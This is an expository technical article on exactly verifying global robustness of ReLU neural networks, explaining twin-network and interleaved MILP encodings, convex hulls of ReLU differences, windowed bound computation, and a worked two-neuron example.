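# Twin-network and interleaved mixed-integer encodings for exact verification of two-run properties of neural networks

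## The two-copy question as a mixed-integer program

A neural network is a function computed in layers, each of which forms weighted sums of its inputs and applies a simple non-linear rule to the sums. Neural network verification tries to prove that statements about a network hold for every input in a region, whereas testing can only sample some of them. Most of these statements concern one run at a time, for example that a collision-avoidance network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close and on a collision course. Others compare two runs. The best known of these is global robustness, which holds when no two nearby inputs, anywhere in the domain, give outputs that differ by more than a set amount. One way to decide a two-run statement exactly is to write two copies of the network into one mixed-integer linear program (MILP), an optimisation problem with linear constraints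 in which some variables must be whole numbers, here 0 or 1.

*Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding* (Wang, Huang and Zhu, 2022) simulates a cruise control system in which a car follows another with the help of a small camera. A neural network estimates the gap from the image, and a feedback rule computes an acceleration from that estimate and the car's own speed. The paper's analysis of the control loop shows that the car stays safe as long as the estimate is never off by more than 0.14, in the simulation's units. The paper takes the network's ordinary inaccuracy to be its worst error on the dataset, 0.0730, which leaves about 0.067 for the error that a slight disturbance of the pixels can add.

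So the safety case depends on how far the estimate can move when every pixel may shift by up to 2/255. The limit has to hold for every image in the input domain, because nobody knows which images the camera will capture on the next drive. Wang and colleagues proved an upper limit of 0.0568, which is small enough. The proof does not cover the 0.0730, which is still an empirical figure. They also attacked the images in simulation. At 2/255 the error never left the safe band in more than 1000 minutes of driving, while at 10/255 about 17% of the simulations reached unsafe states.

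The networks here use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which passes a positive number on unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Write x₀ for the input. Layer i then computes

yᵢ = Wᵢxᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ,  xᵢ = max(yᵢ, 0),

where the matrix Wᵢ and the vector bᵢ hold the weights and biases that training has already settled. The last layer often has no ReLU. F(x₀) stands for the network's output.

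Local robustness starts from one fixed input. It holds at that input if every other input within distance δ gets the same class, or, for a network that outputs a number, nearly the same number. Distance here means the largest change in any single coordinate, the L∞ norm. Global robustness frees both inputs: for every pair x₀, x̂₀ in the domain X with ‖x̂₀ − x₀‖∞ ≤ δ, the outputs must satisfy |F(x̂₀) − F(x₀)| ≤ ε. (The letters vary between papers. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, use ε for the inputs and δ for the outputs.)

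When the second input is free, a single run can no longer refute the property. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, point out that in a local check the right class is known beforehand, so one run on a suspicious input settles whether it is a counterexample. A global check has no such reference, so only a pair of inputs can be a counterexample. Computer scientists call a statement that relates several runs of the same system a hyperproperty.

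Even a great many local checks cannot guarantee global robustness. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024) note in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* that a finite set of small neighbourhoods cannot practically cover a high-dimensional input space, and that robustness in the neighbourhoods checked does not carry over to the rest.

The global property becomes an optimisation problem almost by itself:

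maximise |F(x̂₀) − F(x₀)|
subject to x₀, x̂₀ ∈ X and ‖x̂₀ − x₀‖∞ ≤ δ.

The optimum is the smallest ε for which the network is globally robust at that δ, and the two inputs that attain it are a concrete worst case. The absolute value can be dropped because the constraints treat the two inputs alike. Swapping them flips the sign of the difference, so maximising F(x̂₀) − F(x₀) gives the same result. The distance condition is also linear, since it is just −δ ≤ x̂₀ − x₀ ≤ δ in each coordinate. If X is a box, as it usually is, the ReLU is the only part that a linear program cannot express.

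### One ReLU, one binary

Take a single neuron with input y and output x = max(y, 0), and suppose that y always lies between two known bounds, L ≤ y ≤ U, with L below zero and U above it. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, encode it with one binary variable a and four inequalities:

x ≥ 0
x ≥ y
x ≤ U·a
x ≤ y − L(1 − a)

When a = 1, the fourth line becomes x ≤ y, which together with x ≥ y forces x = y. The first line then requires y ≥ 0, and the third becomes x ≤ U, which holds anyway. This is the active state, in which the neuron passes its input on. When a = 0, the third line becomes x ≤ 0, so x = 0, and the second line requires y ≤ 0. The fourth becomes 0 ≤ y − L, which also holds anyway. This is the inactive state.

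The constraints also prevent a solver from picking the wrong state. With L = −2, U = 3 and y = 2, setting a = 0 would require both x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 2. With y = −1, setting a = 1 would require both x ≤ −1 and x ≥ 0. Both values of a are feasible only at y = 0, where both give x = 0. The encoding therefore allows exactly the ReLU's input-output pairs, provided that L and U are valid bounds and ignoring the numerical tolerances of real solvers.

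Some neurons need no binary variable. If U ≤ 0, the output is always zero, and if L ≥ 0, the output always equals the input. Such a neuron is stable, and one linear equation describes it. A neuron with L < 0 < U is unstable and needs one binary variable, so tighter bounds can reduce the number of binaries. The fastest way to compute bounds is interval arithmetic, which takes the worst case of each term in the weighted sum separately. Solving a small linear program for each bound is slower but gives tighter results. Tjeng and colleagues start with interval arithmetic and solve linear programs only where the sign of y is still undetermined.

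The bounds help more when the input region is small. Tjeng and colleagues verified local robustness for networks with over 100,000 ReLUs, partly because a small ball around one image leaves a large fraction of the neurons stable. In an ablation on a classifier of handwritten digits, they computed the bounds as if the perturbed image could lie anywhere in the input domain and imposed the small ball only afterwards. The mean time to solve one MILP rose from 0.08 to 56.47 seconds, and the mean number of nodes in the search tree rose from about 2 to about 650. A global question resembles this slower setting, because its first input can lie anywhere in X.

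### Relaxation and search

Linear programs with only continuous variables are easy by comparison, and the binaries are what makes a MILP hard. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that even simple questions about a ReLU network's inputs and outputs are NP-complete, so nobody should expect a method that is fast in every case. The usual first move is to drop the whole-number requirement and let a take any value between 0 and 1. This gives the LP relaxation. Eliminating a from the four inequalities leaves x ≥ 0, x ≥ y and

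x ≤ U(y − L)/(U − L).

On a plot of x against y, the relaxation replaces the ReLU's bent line with a triangle whose two lower sides are that line. Every real run of the network still satisfies the relaxed constraints, but so do some impossible ones. For example, with L = −2 and U = 3, an input of y = 0 may now produce any output from 0 to 1.2. The relaxed maximum is therefore never below the true one. If it is at most ε, the property holds. If it is above ε, the result is inconclusive, because the pair of inputs that produced it may be a false alarm. Fukuda and colleagues explain that one can check this by running the real network on both inputs.

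Branch and bound turns this one-sided estimate into an exact answer. The solver picks a neuron whose a is fractional in the relaxed solution and creates two subproblems, one with a = 0 and one with a = 1. In each, that ReLU becomes a linear equation, so its triangle disappears and the relaxation tightens. The solver repeats this within each subproblem. It also finds genuine pairs of runs, each of which gives a lower bound on the true maximum. A subproblem whose relaxed bound is no higher than the best genuine value cannot improve on it, so the solver discards it. When no subproblems remain, the best genuine value is the exact optimum.

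This kind of search is sound, so every property it reports as proved holds, and complete, so it settles every question given enough time. If it is stopped early, it still bounds the true maximum, which lies between the value of the best genuine pair found and the largest relaxed bound among the remaining subproblems.

With n binary variables, there are up to 2ⁿ assignments to search. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) therefore gives the complexity of Tjeng and colleagues' verifier as exponential in the number of unstable neurons. The search tends to be smaller in practice. On prototype collision-avoidance networks for unmanned aircraft, with 300 ReLUs each, Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs settled all the others.

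The details of the formulation also strongly affect solving time. In the same paper, the commercial solver Gurobi finished three of eight simple queries within the four-hour limit, whereas Reluplex finished all eight. Tjeng and colleagues later reported that their MILP verifier, which used better bounds and a tighter encoding, found the smallest perturbation that changes the class two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex. MILP is still used for local robustness. In *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* (2026), the property holds exactly when the optimal value of such a program is below zero.

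### Two copies in one program

For local robustness one copy of the network is enough, because the output at the fixed input is a constant that one can compute beforehand. With both inputs free, both runs have to be inside the program. The idea goes back to a short passage near the end of *Reluplex*. Katz and colleagues encode "two side-by-side copies" of the network with separate inputs, and check whether inputs at most δ apart always give outputs at most ε apart. Reluplex itself does not solve MILPs. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, with rules that repair violated ReLUs and split on them when repair fails. Wang and colleagues put the same two copies into MILP form and named the construction the basic twin-network encoding, here the basic twin encoding for short. Written out, with hats on everything that belongs to the second copy, it reads:

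maximise F(x̂₀) − F(x₀)
subject to
x₀, x̂₀ ∈ X and −δ ≤ x̂₀ − x₀ ≤ δ,
yᵢ = Wᵢxᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ and ŷᵢ = Wᵢx̂ᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ for every layer i,
the four ReLU inequalities for (y, x, a) and again for (ŷ, x̂, â) at every unstable neuron.

Each copy encodes its stable neurons with linear equations. Only the distance condition and the objective involve variables from both runs. The remaining constraints describe two separate networks with the same weights.

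Both inputs range over the same domain, so a neuron has the same bounds L and U in both copies and is unstable in both or neither. With n unstable neurons per copy, the program has 2n binaries. Each unstable neuron has four joint activation states (a, â): inactive in both copies, active in both, active only in the first, or active only in the second. The pair therefore has up to 4ⁿ assignments. For n = 30, that is up to about a billion billion, compared with about a billion for a single copy.

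The count is an upper bound, and branch and bound normally stays far below it. Many joint states cannot occur when the two inputs are close together, though the basic encoding has no constraint that directly excludes them. Still, Katz and colleagues could prove global robustness only on small networks, which they attributed to the doubled number of ReLUs and the lack of a small input region to shrink the problem. Global verification continues to lag behind local verification. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) reports that earlier global verifiers built on satisfiability solvers handle at most tens of neurons, while local tools handle thousands.

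The search is large, and the relaxation also loses the fact that the two runs are close, because it is applied to each copy separately. Take the neuron with L = −2 and U = 3 again, and set δ = 0, so that both copies receive the same input and the true difference is zero. At y = ŷ = 0, the first copy's triangle allows x = 0 and the second copy's allows x̂ = 1.2. The relaxed program therefore allows a difference of 1.2 between two identical runs. A smaller perturbation cannot remove this slack, which depends only on L and U, and these come from the whole domain. The solver has to remove it by branching, neuron by neuron, unless the program also contains difference variables that propagate the closeness from layer to layer.

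### The question for classifiers

A limit on how far the output may move suits a network that estimates a distance. For a classifier, which picks the class with the highest score, the question is whether the chosen class changes. Scores can change a lot without affecting that choice, and a tiny change can alter it if two classes are nearly tied.

No classifier that uses at least two classes can satisfy the obvious definition, that no perturbation of up to δ per pixel ever changes the class of any input. A straight line between two images of different classes, with pixel values between 0 and 1, can be divided into steps that each change every pixel by at most δ. With δ = 2/255, 128 steps are enough, because no pixel changes by more than 1 in total. If no step may change the class, the two images must have the same class, which is a contradiction. Boetius and Leue also conclude that requiring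 a single class within every small ball forces a single class everywhere. The line must cross a decision boundary, and some allowed perturbation will always change the class of inputs right beside it.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen state this for every non-trivial perturbation, which is a little too broad taken literally. If a classifier ignores the top-left pixel, blacking out that pixel never changes the predicted class. But the walk proves the claim for the L∞ perturbations that most of this literature studies.

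One way to repair the definition is to limit the change in the scores instead, as Katz and colleagues do. Another is to give the network an extra output class that marks inputs where it is not robust, and to require that two nearby inputs share a class unless one of them is marked. Boetius and Leue also formalise this version and note that it still tolerates non-robust behaviour on inputs that are pure noise. It applies only to networks with the extra output class.

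Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen leave the network as it is and restrict the inputs by confidence. The confidence in class c is the score of c minus the highest score of any other class, so it is positive exactly when the network picks c. They then look for the minimal globally robust bound: the lowest confidence γ such that every input placed in c with confidence at least γ stays in c under every allowed perturbation. (Their own letter for this is δ, which here remains the distance between inputs.)

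A MILP solver cannot directly solve "find the lowest γ such that for all inputs…" because the condition covers infinitely many inputs. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen instead search for the most confident input that some allowed perturbation pushes out of class c, with the input and the perturbation as variables to optimise over. The answers to the two problems differ only by the smallest step that the computer's number format can represent.

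The program again consists of two copies of the network. In the first copy, the score of c must exceed every other score by at least γ. In the second copy, which runs on the perturbed input, a rival class t must have the highest score. The solver maximises γ once for each rival, and the largest result is the bound. The bound ranges from practically zero, for a perturbation that never changes any class, to the highest confidence that the network ever assigns to c, for a perturbation that can rewrite the whole image.

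In one experiment, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen examined when a black 3×3 square in the middle of the image can make a small convolutional network read a digit as a 3 instead of a 2. Their verifier found the exact bound within a three-hour limit. Estimates from sampling inputs were about three times too low, so inputs well above the sampled threshold could still flip. They acknowledge a weakness in the exact bound, which covers every possible input, including meaningless noise, because nobody has a formal description of which images are meaningful. The threshold for real photographs or digits may be lower.

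An answer to the score question also gives a rough answer to this one. If no score can move by more than ε, the score of c falls by at most ε and the best rival's score rises by at most ε, so the confidence drops by at most 2ε. Any input with confidence above 2ε therefore keeps its class. This threshold may be much too cautious, because the two worst-case changes need not occur on the same pair of inputs. The program that maximises γ directly avoids this problem.

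## Difference variables that link the copies layer by layer

To carry the closeness of the two runs from layer to layer, Wang and colleagues track the distance between them at every hidden neuron. For a neuron with input y and output x in the first copy, and ŷ and x̂ in the second, they introduce two difference variables:

Δy = ŷ − y
Δx = x̂ − x = relu(y + Δy) − relu(y)

Δy is the difference just before the ReLU, and Δx is the difference just after it. At the input, Δx₀ = x̂₀ − x₀, and the distance condition becomes −δ ≤ Δx₀ ≤ δ in each coordinate. The output difference is the quantity to maximise. The paper calls this construction the interleaving twin-network encoding, shortened here to the interleaved twin encoding.

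Differences pass easily through the weighted sums. Subtracting the first copy's equation from the second's gives

Δyᵢ = (Wᵢx̂ᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ) − (Wᵢxᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ) = WᵢΔxᵢ₋₁.

The bias cancels in the difference between the two runs, and the weights act on that difference exactly as they act on a single run. The same holds for convolutions and average pooling, which are also weighted sums. Max pooling outputs the largest of several values, so it has to be rewritten first. *A Tool for Neural Network Global Robustness Certification and Training* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up from the same group, uses the identity max(s, t) = t + relu(s − t) to express it as a subtraction, a ReLU and an addition.

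### Why the new variables alone do not help

Adding these variables and equations to the basic twin encoding does not change its bound. The existing variables determine every Δ, and the equation Δyᵢ = WᵢΔxᵢ₋₁ follows from the two copies' own equations, so each feasible point of the old program extends to exactly one feasible point of the new program, with the same objective value. This holds whether or not the binary variables are required to be integers, so the optimum of the LP relaxation is also unchanged.

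In the earlier example with L = −2, U = 3 and δ = 0, the relaxation allowed x = 0 and x̂ = 1.2. The values Δy = 0 and Δx = 1.2 satisfy the linear definitions of the new variables, so the false difference passes to the next layer.

The same thing happens in a different kind of verifier. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* describes a method that encloses the values of each layer in a zonotope, the set of points reached by adding bounded multiples of fixed vectors, called generators, to a centre point. It uses one zonotope for each run and another for their difference. The paper notes that the three must share their generators, since otherwise the bound on the difference would be no tighter than the bound from subtracting the two separate analyses.

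Any improvement must therefore come from the non-linear part of the definition, Δx = relu(y + Δy) − relu(y). The two separate triangles lose the connection between Δx and Δy, and a new constraint must restore as much of it as a linear program can express. This requires bounds on Δy.

### What a ReLU does to a difference

Each of the four joint activation states gives a simple formula for Δx:

| State (a, â) | What holds | Δx |
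|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | y ≥ 0 and ŷ ≥ 0 | Δy |
| (0, 0) | y ≤ 0 and ŷ ≤ 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | y ≤ 0 ≤ ŷ | ŷ, which equals Δy + y |
| (1, 0) | ŷ ≤ 0 ≤ y | −y, which equals Δy − ŷ |

In the state (0, 1), Δx equals ŷ, which is at least zero, and it also equals Δy plus a number that is at most zero, so 0 ≤ Δx ≤ Δy. In the state (1, 0), the signs are reversed and Δy ≤ Δx ≤ 0. In the other two states, Δx equals 0 or Δy. Δx therefore always lies between 0 and Δy, so a ReLU can shrink a difference but cannot enlarge it or flip its sign.

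On a plot of Δx against Δy, this region consists of two triangles that touch at the origin. If Δy ranges over an interval [l, u] with l ≤ 0 ≤ u, one triangle has corners (0, 0), (u, 0) and (u, u), and the other has corners (0, 0), (l, 0) and (l, l). If y can take any value, every point in both triangles comes from some pair of runs. For a positive Δy and any t between 0 and Δy, choosing y = t − Δy makes the first run inactive and the second output t, so Δx = t. For a negative Δy and any t between Δy and 0, choosing y = −t makes the first run output −t and the second output 0, so again Δx = t.

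A linear program cannot describe two triangles that meet at a point, because its feasible region must be convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The best available substitute is the convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains both triangles. Its corners are (l, l), (l, 0), (u, 0) and (u, u). The upper edge runs from (l, 0) to (u, u) and the lower edge from (l, l) to (u, 0), which gives

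l(u − Δy)/(u − l) ≤ Δx ≤ u(Δy − l)/(u − l).

At Δy = u the formula gives 0 ≤ Δx ≤ u, and at Δy = l it gives l ≤ Δx ≤ 0, as it should. Wang and colleagues set l to the smaller of 0 and the lower bound on Δy, and u to the larger of 0 and the upper bound, so the formula also covers a difference whose sign is known. If Δy is never negative, for example, then l = 0 and the formula becomes 0 ≤ Δx ≤ Δy, which is a single triangle. If l and u are both zero, the formula would divide by zero, and the right constraint is Δx = 0.

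For the neuron above with δ = 0, the constraint Δx = 0 removes the false difference of 1.2. If Δy ranges over [−0.1, 0.1], the neuron can contribute a difference of at most 0.1, whatever L and U are, so the slack now shrinks with the perturbation.

### Where the hull is loose

The hull fills the gaps between the two triangles, which adds an area of u·|l| to their combined area of (u² + l²)/2. The addition is largest relative to the triangles when l = −u. This is always the case for global robustness, because swapping the two inputs flips the sign of every Δy and so makes its true range symmetric around zero. If a computed interval is not symmetric, one can safely use the smaller of |l| and u on both sides.

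With the range written as [−d, d], the hull simplifies to

(Δy − d)/2 ≤ Δx ≤ (Δy + d)/2.

This is a band of slope one half, and half of its area consists of points that no real pair of runs can produce. The error is largest at Δy = 0, where the true Δx is zero but the band allows anything from −d/2 to d/2. Fukuda and colleagues remove the unreachable half by treating Δy ≤ 0 and Δy ≥ 0 as separate cases, each of which leaves a single triangle.

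The hull also leaves out y. If y = 2 and Δy lies within ±0.1, the neuron is active in both runs and Δx equals Δy, but the band still allows Δx any value in a strip of height 0.1. For a neuron whose input ranges from −2 to 3, y is within 0.1 of zero in only a small part of that range. Unless its values cluster around zero, most pairs of runs therefore lie exactly on the line Δx = Δy or the line Δx = 0, while the band also covers everything in between. Splitting on the sign of Δy does not remove this looseness, because each resulting triangle also leaves out y. Only the binaries, which record the activation states, remove it completely.

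Even so, the band is much better than separate limits on each Δx, because it keeps a linear part of each difference that can cancel in later layers. Suppose two neurons in one layer have the same incoming weights but different biases, so they receive the same Δy, and the next layer subtracts one output from the other. If the program only contains the limits −d ≤ Δx ≤ d for each neuron, the result can be as large as 2d. With the band, each Δx is Δy/2 plus an error of at most d/2. The Δy/2 terms cancel, and the errors, which can vary independently, add up to at most d. A real pair of runs attains this bound when one neuron is active in both runs, the other is inactive in both and Δy = d.

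Wang and colleagues use the hull in place of the second copy's triangle. The first copy keeps its ordinary relaxation, and the second copy's output is x + Δx. This works well for small perturbations but is not always an improvement. If the inputs may differ so much that Δy ranges over [−5, 5] at the neuron with L = −2 and U = 3, the hull allows an output difference of 2.5 at Δy = 0, while two separate triangles allow only 1.2. The hull alone can also give a ReLU a negative output. With x = 0, Δy = 0 and d = 0.1, it allows Δx = −0.05, so x̂ = −0.05.

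Keeping the constraints on the second copy and adding the hull to them solves both problems. Fukuda and colleagues write out a linear program of this kind, with the weighted sums of both copies, the equation that passes differences through the weights, a relaxation of each copy's ReLUs, and the hull. (They subtract the second copy from the first, which only reverses the signs.) They bound each unstable ReLU from below with one line instead of the triangle's two, so their relaxation of each copy is a little looser.

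They also include rules from RaVeN, an earlier approximate verifier, that depend on which neurons are stable. If a neuron is active for all allowed inputs in both copies, Δx = Δy. If it is always inactive in both, Δx = 0. If it is always inactive in the second copy only, the difference is the size of the first copy's output, and the ordinary relaxation of that one ReLU applies. In a global check, both copies start with the same bounds, so such mixed cases appear only once the search has fixed a neuron's state in one copy.

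### Why the layers have to come in order

Writing the hull at a neuron requires the bounds l and u on its Δy. For a neuron in the first hidden layer, |Δy| is at most δ times the sum of the absolute weights, because each coordinate of Δx₀ is at most δ in absolute value. With weights 2 and −1 and δ = 0.1, this gives l = −0.3 and u = 0.3. The hulls then bound this layer's Δx values, which in turn bound the Δy values of the second layer, so the hulls must be built one layer at a time.

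These intervals must be valid bounds. If one is too narrow, the hull cuts off real pairs of runs and the proof may be wrong. An interval that is too wide only loosens the result, but the looseness builds up because a wider interval at one layer makes the hulls there taller and widens the intervals at the next.

The method that takes the least computation is to bound each term in the weighted sum separately, assuming the worst case. The limit on a neuron's |Δy| is then the sum of the previous layer's limits, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. If every neuron in a layer has absolute weights that add up to 4, the layer can quadruple the limit, and three such layers can multiply it by 64, even if most of the terms would cancel in any real pair of runs. Wang and colleagues keep some of the cancellation by solving a small optimisation problem for each interval.

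### Windows and the sweep

Solving each of these problems over all the layers back to the input would take a lot of computation in a deep network, so the algorithm goes back only a few layers at a time. The number of consecutive layers it optimises together is called the window. Wang and colleagues credit the idea to work from 2020 on bounding the outputs of a single run, and adapt it to pairs of runs.

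A problem with window size w that ends at layer i starts from the outputs of layer i − w, with ranges for each xᵢ₋w and Δxᵢ₋w taken from earlier steps. It contains the interleaved encoding of the layers in between, with their hulls and triangles. Each coordinate at the start of the window can vary freely within its range, so the solver may combine values that no input to the real network produces together. A longer window excludes more of these combinations but makes each problem larger.

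The difference variables make such cuts useful for global robustness. In the basic encoding, one window can pass only the ranges of x and x̂ to the next. If both ranges are [0, 3], the next problem can choose x = 0 and x̂ = 3, even if the two runs never differ by more than 0.1 at that neuron. The first cut would therefore discard the information that the inputs are close. The interleaved encoding preserves it by passing on the interval for Δx.

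The algorithm takes as input the network, the domain X, the perturbation δ, a preset window size K (the paper writes W, which here stands for the weights) and the number r of neurons to keep exact.

1. Set the range of x₀ to X and the range of Δx₀ to [−δ, δ] in each coordinate.
2. Go through the layers from i = 1 to i = n, and at each layer set the actual window to w = min(i, K).
3. For each neuron of layer i, cut out the part of the last w layers that feeds into it, ending just before its ReLU. Solve for the ranges of y and Δy. The paper calls this problem LpRelaxY.
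4. Add the neuron's ReLU, using the ranges from step 3 to write its relaxation. Solve for the ranges of x and Δx. This problem is LpRelaxX.
5. After the last layer, return the largest absolute value in the range of the output difference. This number is at least as large as the true ε.

The fourth line of the printed pseudocode has w = max(i, W), but it should have min instead of max, because the paper's text requires that a window ending at layer i be no deeper than i. With max and a preset window of 3, the first layer's window would start two layers before the input. The tenth layer's window would cover all ten layers up to that point, which defeats the purpose of limiting the window.

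Steps 3 and 4 each compute two ranges, and each range takes one minimisation and one maximisation. That makes up to eight small programs per neuron, or up to 40,000 for a network with 5,000 hidden neurons. The size of each program depends on the window, not on the depth of the network.

The two steps are separate because the ReLU's relaxation needs L, U, l and u, and LpRelaxY supplies all four. If the ReLU added in step 4 is relaxed, LpRelaxX cannot make the interval for Δx narrower than that for Δy, because step 3 has already found a point with Δy = u and the hull allows Δx = u there. If that ReLU stays exact, LpRelaxX can give a narrower interval. For example, the largest Δy may occur only where the neuron is inactive in both runs, where Δx = 0.

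### Selective refinement

Relaxing every ReLU turns each window's problem into a linear program that is fast to solve. In a later summary of the work, Wang and colleagues warn that this approximation may be too inaccurate. They address this with selective refinement, which keeps the ReLU relations of r neurons exact and relaxes the rest. An exact Δx depends on the neuron's state in both copies, so each unstable neuron that is kept exact generally needs two binary variables.

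To choose the neurons, the algorithm scores each one by the worst error its relaxation could cause, measured as the greatest vertical distance between the relaxation's upper and lower bounds. For an ordinary ReLU, the triangle is tallest at y = 0, where its height is −UL/(U − L). With L = −2 and U = 3, this is 1.2. For the difference relation, the vertical distance between the hull's two edges changes linearly from |l| at the left end to u at the right end, so the score is the larger of |l| and u.

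For a symmetric interval, the difference score is therefore d, although the hull extends at most d/2 beyond the two triangles. The score is still sensible because the relaxed value of Δx can be wrong by as much as d. Real pairs of runs can reach the points at both ends of the hull, but each point requires a different y, and only one value of Δx is correct once y and Δy are fixed.

A larger r gives tighter bounds but takes more time. Wang and colleagues used a window of 2 and refined half of the neurons in small networks that predict the fuel consumption of cars. For larger networks that classify handwritten digits, they used a window of 3 and refined 30 neurons in each layer. A window of 3 that ends just before a ReLU contains two layers of hidden ReLUs, so each LpRelaxY problem for the digit networks has at most about 60 exact neurons, or 120 binaries, even when the network has thousands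 of neurons.

### Passing the hull backwards without a solver

The hull is useful outside mixed-integer programming too. The follow-up tool, GROCET, keeps the difference variables and the hull but replaces the optimisation problems with substitution. To find an upper limit on the output difference, it starts at the output and works backwards. At each ReLU it replaces Δx by the hull's upper line if the coefficient of Δx is positive, and by the lower line if it is negative. For example, if two neurons both have Δy in [−d, d], then

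2Δx₁ − 3Δx₂ ≤ (Δy₁ + d) − 3(Δy₂ − d)/2 = Δy₁ − 1.5Δy₂ + 2.5d.

At each weighted sum, the method replaces Δy with the weights times the Δx values of the previous layer. At the input, the upper limit on the output difference has the form C·Δx₀ + c, where C is a vector and c is a constant. Each coordinate of Δx₀ is at most δ in absolute value, so the output difference is at most δ times the sum of the absolute values of C's entries, plus c. The method finds the lower limit the same way.

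The same procedure computes the intervals for Δy, treating each ReLU's input as the output of a smaller network and starting with the earliest ReLU layer. Each calculation goes all the way back to the input, without windows. The procedure uses only matrix operations, so it suits a graphics processor. The paper swaps the labels of the hull's two lines in its formulas, and the line with the positive constant is the upper one.

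GROCET's calculation no longer involves y. The hull depends only on the interval for Δy, which depends only on the weights and δ. The resulting limit therefore holds for every real input, even outside X, and is the same whatever the biases are. This makes the calculation simple, but the limit can never be tighter than the worst case over all possible biases. For example, if a network's hidden neurons are all inactive for every input in X, its output is constant there and its true ε is zero, but GROCET's limit is the same as for a network with the same weights whose neurons are all active. RaVeN's rules for stable neurons would set every hidden Δx to zero in this case, but they need bounds on y, which depend on the biases and on X.

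## A two-neuron network worked by hand

Wang and colleagues illustrate the interleaved encoding on a network small enough to check on paper. It has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output neuron, with a ReLU on all three neurons and no biases. Let x₁ and x₂ be the two coordinates of the input, h₁ and h₂ the outputs of the hidden neurons, and z the output of the network:

h₁ = relu(y₁), where y₁ = x₁ + 0.5x₂
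h₂ = relu(y₂), where y₂ = −0.5x₁ + x₂
z = relu(v), where v = h₁ − h₂

Each input ranges over [−1, 1], and δ = 0.1. The task is to bound Δz, with hats and Δ defined as before. All three neurons are unstable, so the basic twin encoding needs six binaries, but the network is simple enough to solve without them.

### The exact answer

If y₁ ≤ 0, then h₁ = 0, so v cannot be positive and z = 0. If y₁ is positive and y₂ is not, z is just y₁. If both are positive, v = (x₁ + 0.5x₂) − (−0.5x₁ + x₂) = 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂, and z equals v wherever v is positive. The input square therefore splits into wedges that meet at the origin:

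| Region | z | Largest change in z within the region |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ ≥ 0 and 0.5x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ 3x₁ | 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ | 0.1 × (1.5 + 0.5) = 0.2 |
| x₁ ≥ 0 and −2x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ 0.5x₁ | x₁ + 0.5x₂ | 0.1 × (1 + 0.5) = 0.15 |
| everywhere else | 0 | 0 |

Two inputs in different regions cannot make z differ by more than 0.2. Along the straight line between them, z never changes faster than in the steepest region, so the total change is at most what that region would allow. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) proves in general that the Lipschitz constant, the largest possible ratio of output change to input change, equals the largest norm of the gradient, suitably defined at the kinks. In this network the constant is 2.

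For a fixed δ, the Lipschitz constant gives only an upper limit on |Δz|, because the steepest region might be too thin to contain two inputs that are δ apart in the right direction. Here the region is wide enough: the input (0.5, 0.5) gives h₁ = 0.75, h₂ = 0.25 and z = 0.5, while (0.6, 0.4) gives h₁ = 0.8, h₂ = 0.1 and z = 0.7. The exact range of Δz is therefore [−0.2, 0.2].

### Two unlinked copies, layer by layer

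Suppose a verifier bounds each copy separately, one layer at a time, and treats every layer exactly. Both y₁ and y₂ range over [−1.5, 1.5], so h₁ and h₂ range over [0, 1.5]. The output neuron's problem uses only those two ranges. One copy can then have h₁ = 1.5 and h₂ = 0, which gives z = 1.5, while the other has z = 0. The bound is therefore ±1.5, which is 7.5 times the exact answer and does not depend on δ.

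Some of this looseness arises within a single copy. The value h₁ = 1.5 requires x₁ = x₂ = 1, and at that input h₂ is 0.5, not 0. The true maximum of z is 1.25, at the input (1, 0.5). Exact ranges for each copy would still leave a bound of ±1.25, so most of the excess comes from ignoring how close the two runs are.

The same method does well on the local version of the problem. Around the fixed input (0, 0), Wang and colleagues find an exact range of [0, 0.125] for z and a layer-by-layer range of [0, 0.15], which is only 1.2 times as wide. These are the single-copy ranges above divided by ten, because the network has no biases and the input square is one-tenth as wide. In the global problem the square stays large, and only the distance between the two runs is small.

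### Passing on the differences

With difference variables, the first layer also hands over how far apart the two runs can be:

Δy₁ = Δx₁ + 0.5Δx₂, which lies within ±0.15
Δy₂ = −0.5Δx₁ + Δx₂, which also lies within ±0.15

A ReLU cannot enlarge a difference, so Δh₁ and Δh₂ also lie within ±0.15. The output neuron's input difference, Δv = Δh₁ − Δh₂, therefore lies within ±0.3, and so does Δz. This bound is 1.5 times the exact one, down from 7.5 times, although the ranges of h₁ and h₂ are as wide as before.

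The remaining contradiction is between the two hidden neurons. Δh₁ reaches 0.15 only if both inputs rise by 0.1, while Δh₂ reaches −0.15 only if x₁ rises by 0.1 and x₂ falls by 0.1. Both cannot happen together because x₂ would have to rise and fall at once. *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (Liao, Genest and colleagues, 2025) shows the same effect in a single copy of another small network, where the layer-by-layer bound for one neuron is 6. No input reaches that bound because one of its coordinates would have to be both 1 and −1.

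### Adding the linear hull

To remove the contradiction, the program has to keep the inputs in view while it bounds the output. The hull makes this possible without binaries, since for a difference in [−d, d] it is just a band of slope one half. With d = 0.15 at both hidden neurons, it gives

Δh₁ ≤ (Δy₁ + 0.15)/2
Δh₂ ≥ (Δy₂ − 0.15)/2

Subtracting the second line from the first and writing the result in terms of the inputs gives

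Δv ≤ (Δy₁ − Δy₂)/2 + 0.15 = 0.75Δx₁ − 0.25Δx₂ + 0.15.

The right-hand side is largest at Δx₁ = 0.1 and Δx₂ = −0.1, where it equals 0.25. By symmetry, Δv lies within ±0.25 before the output ReLU.

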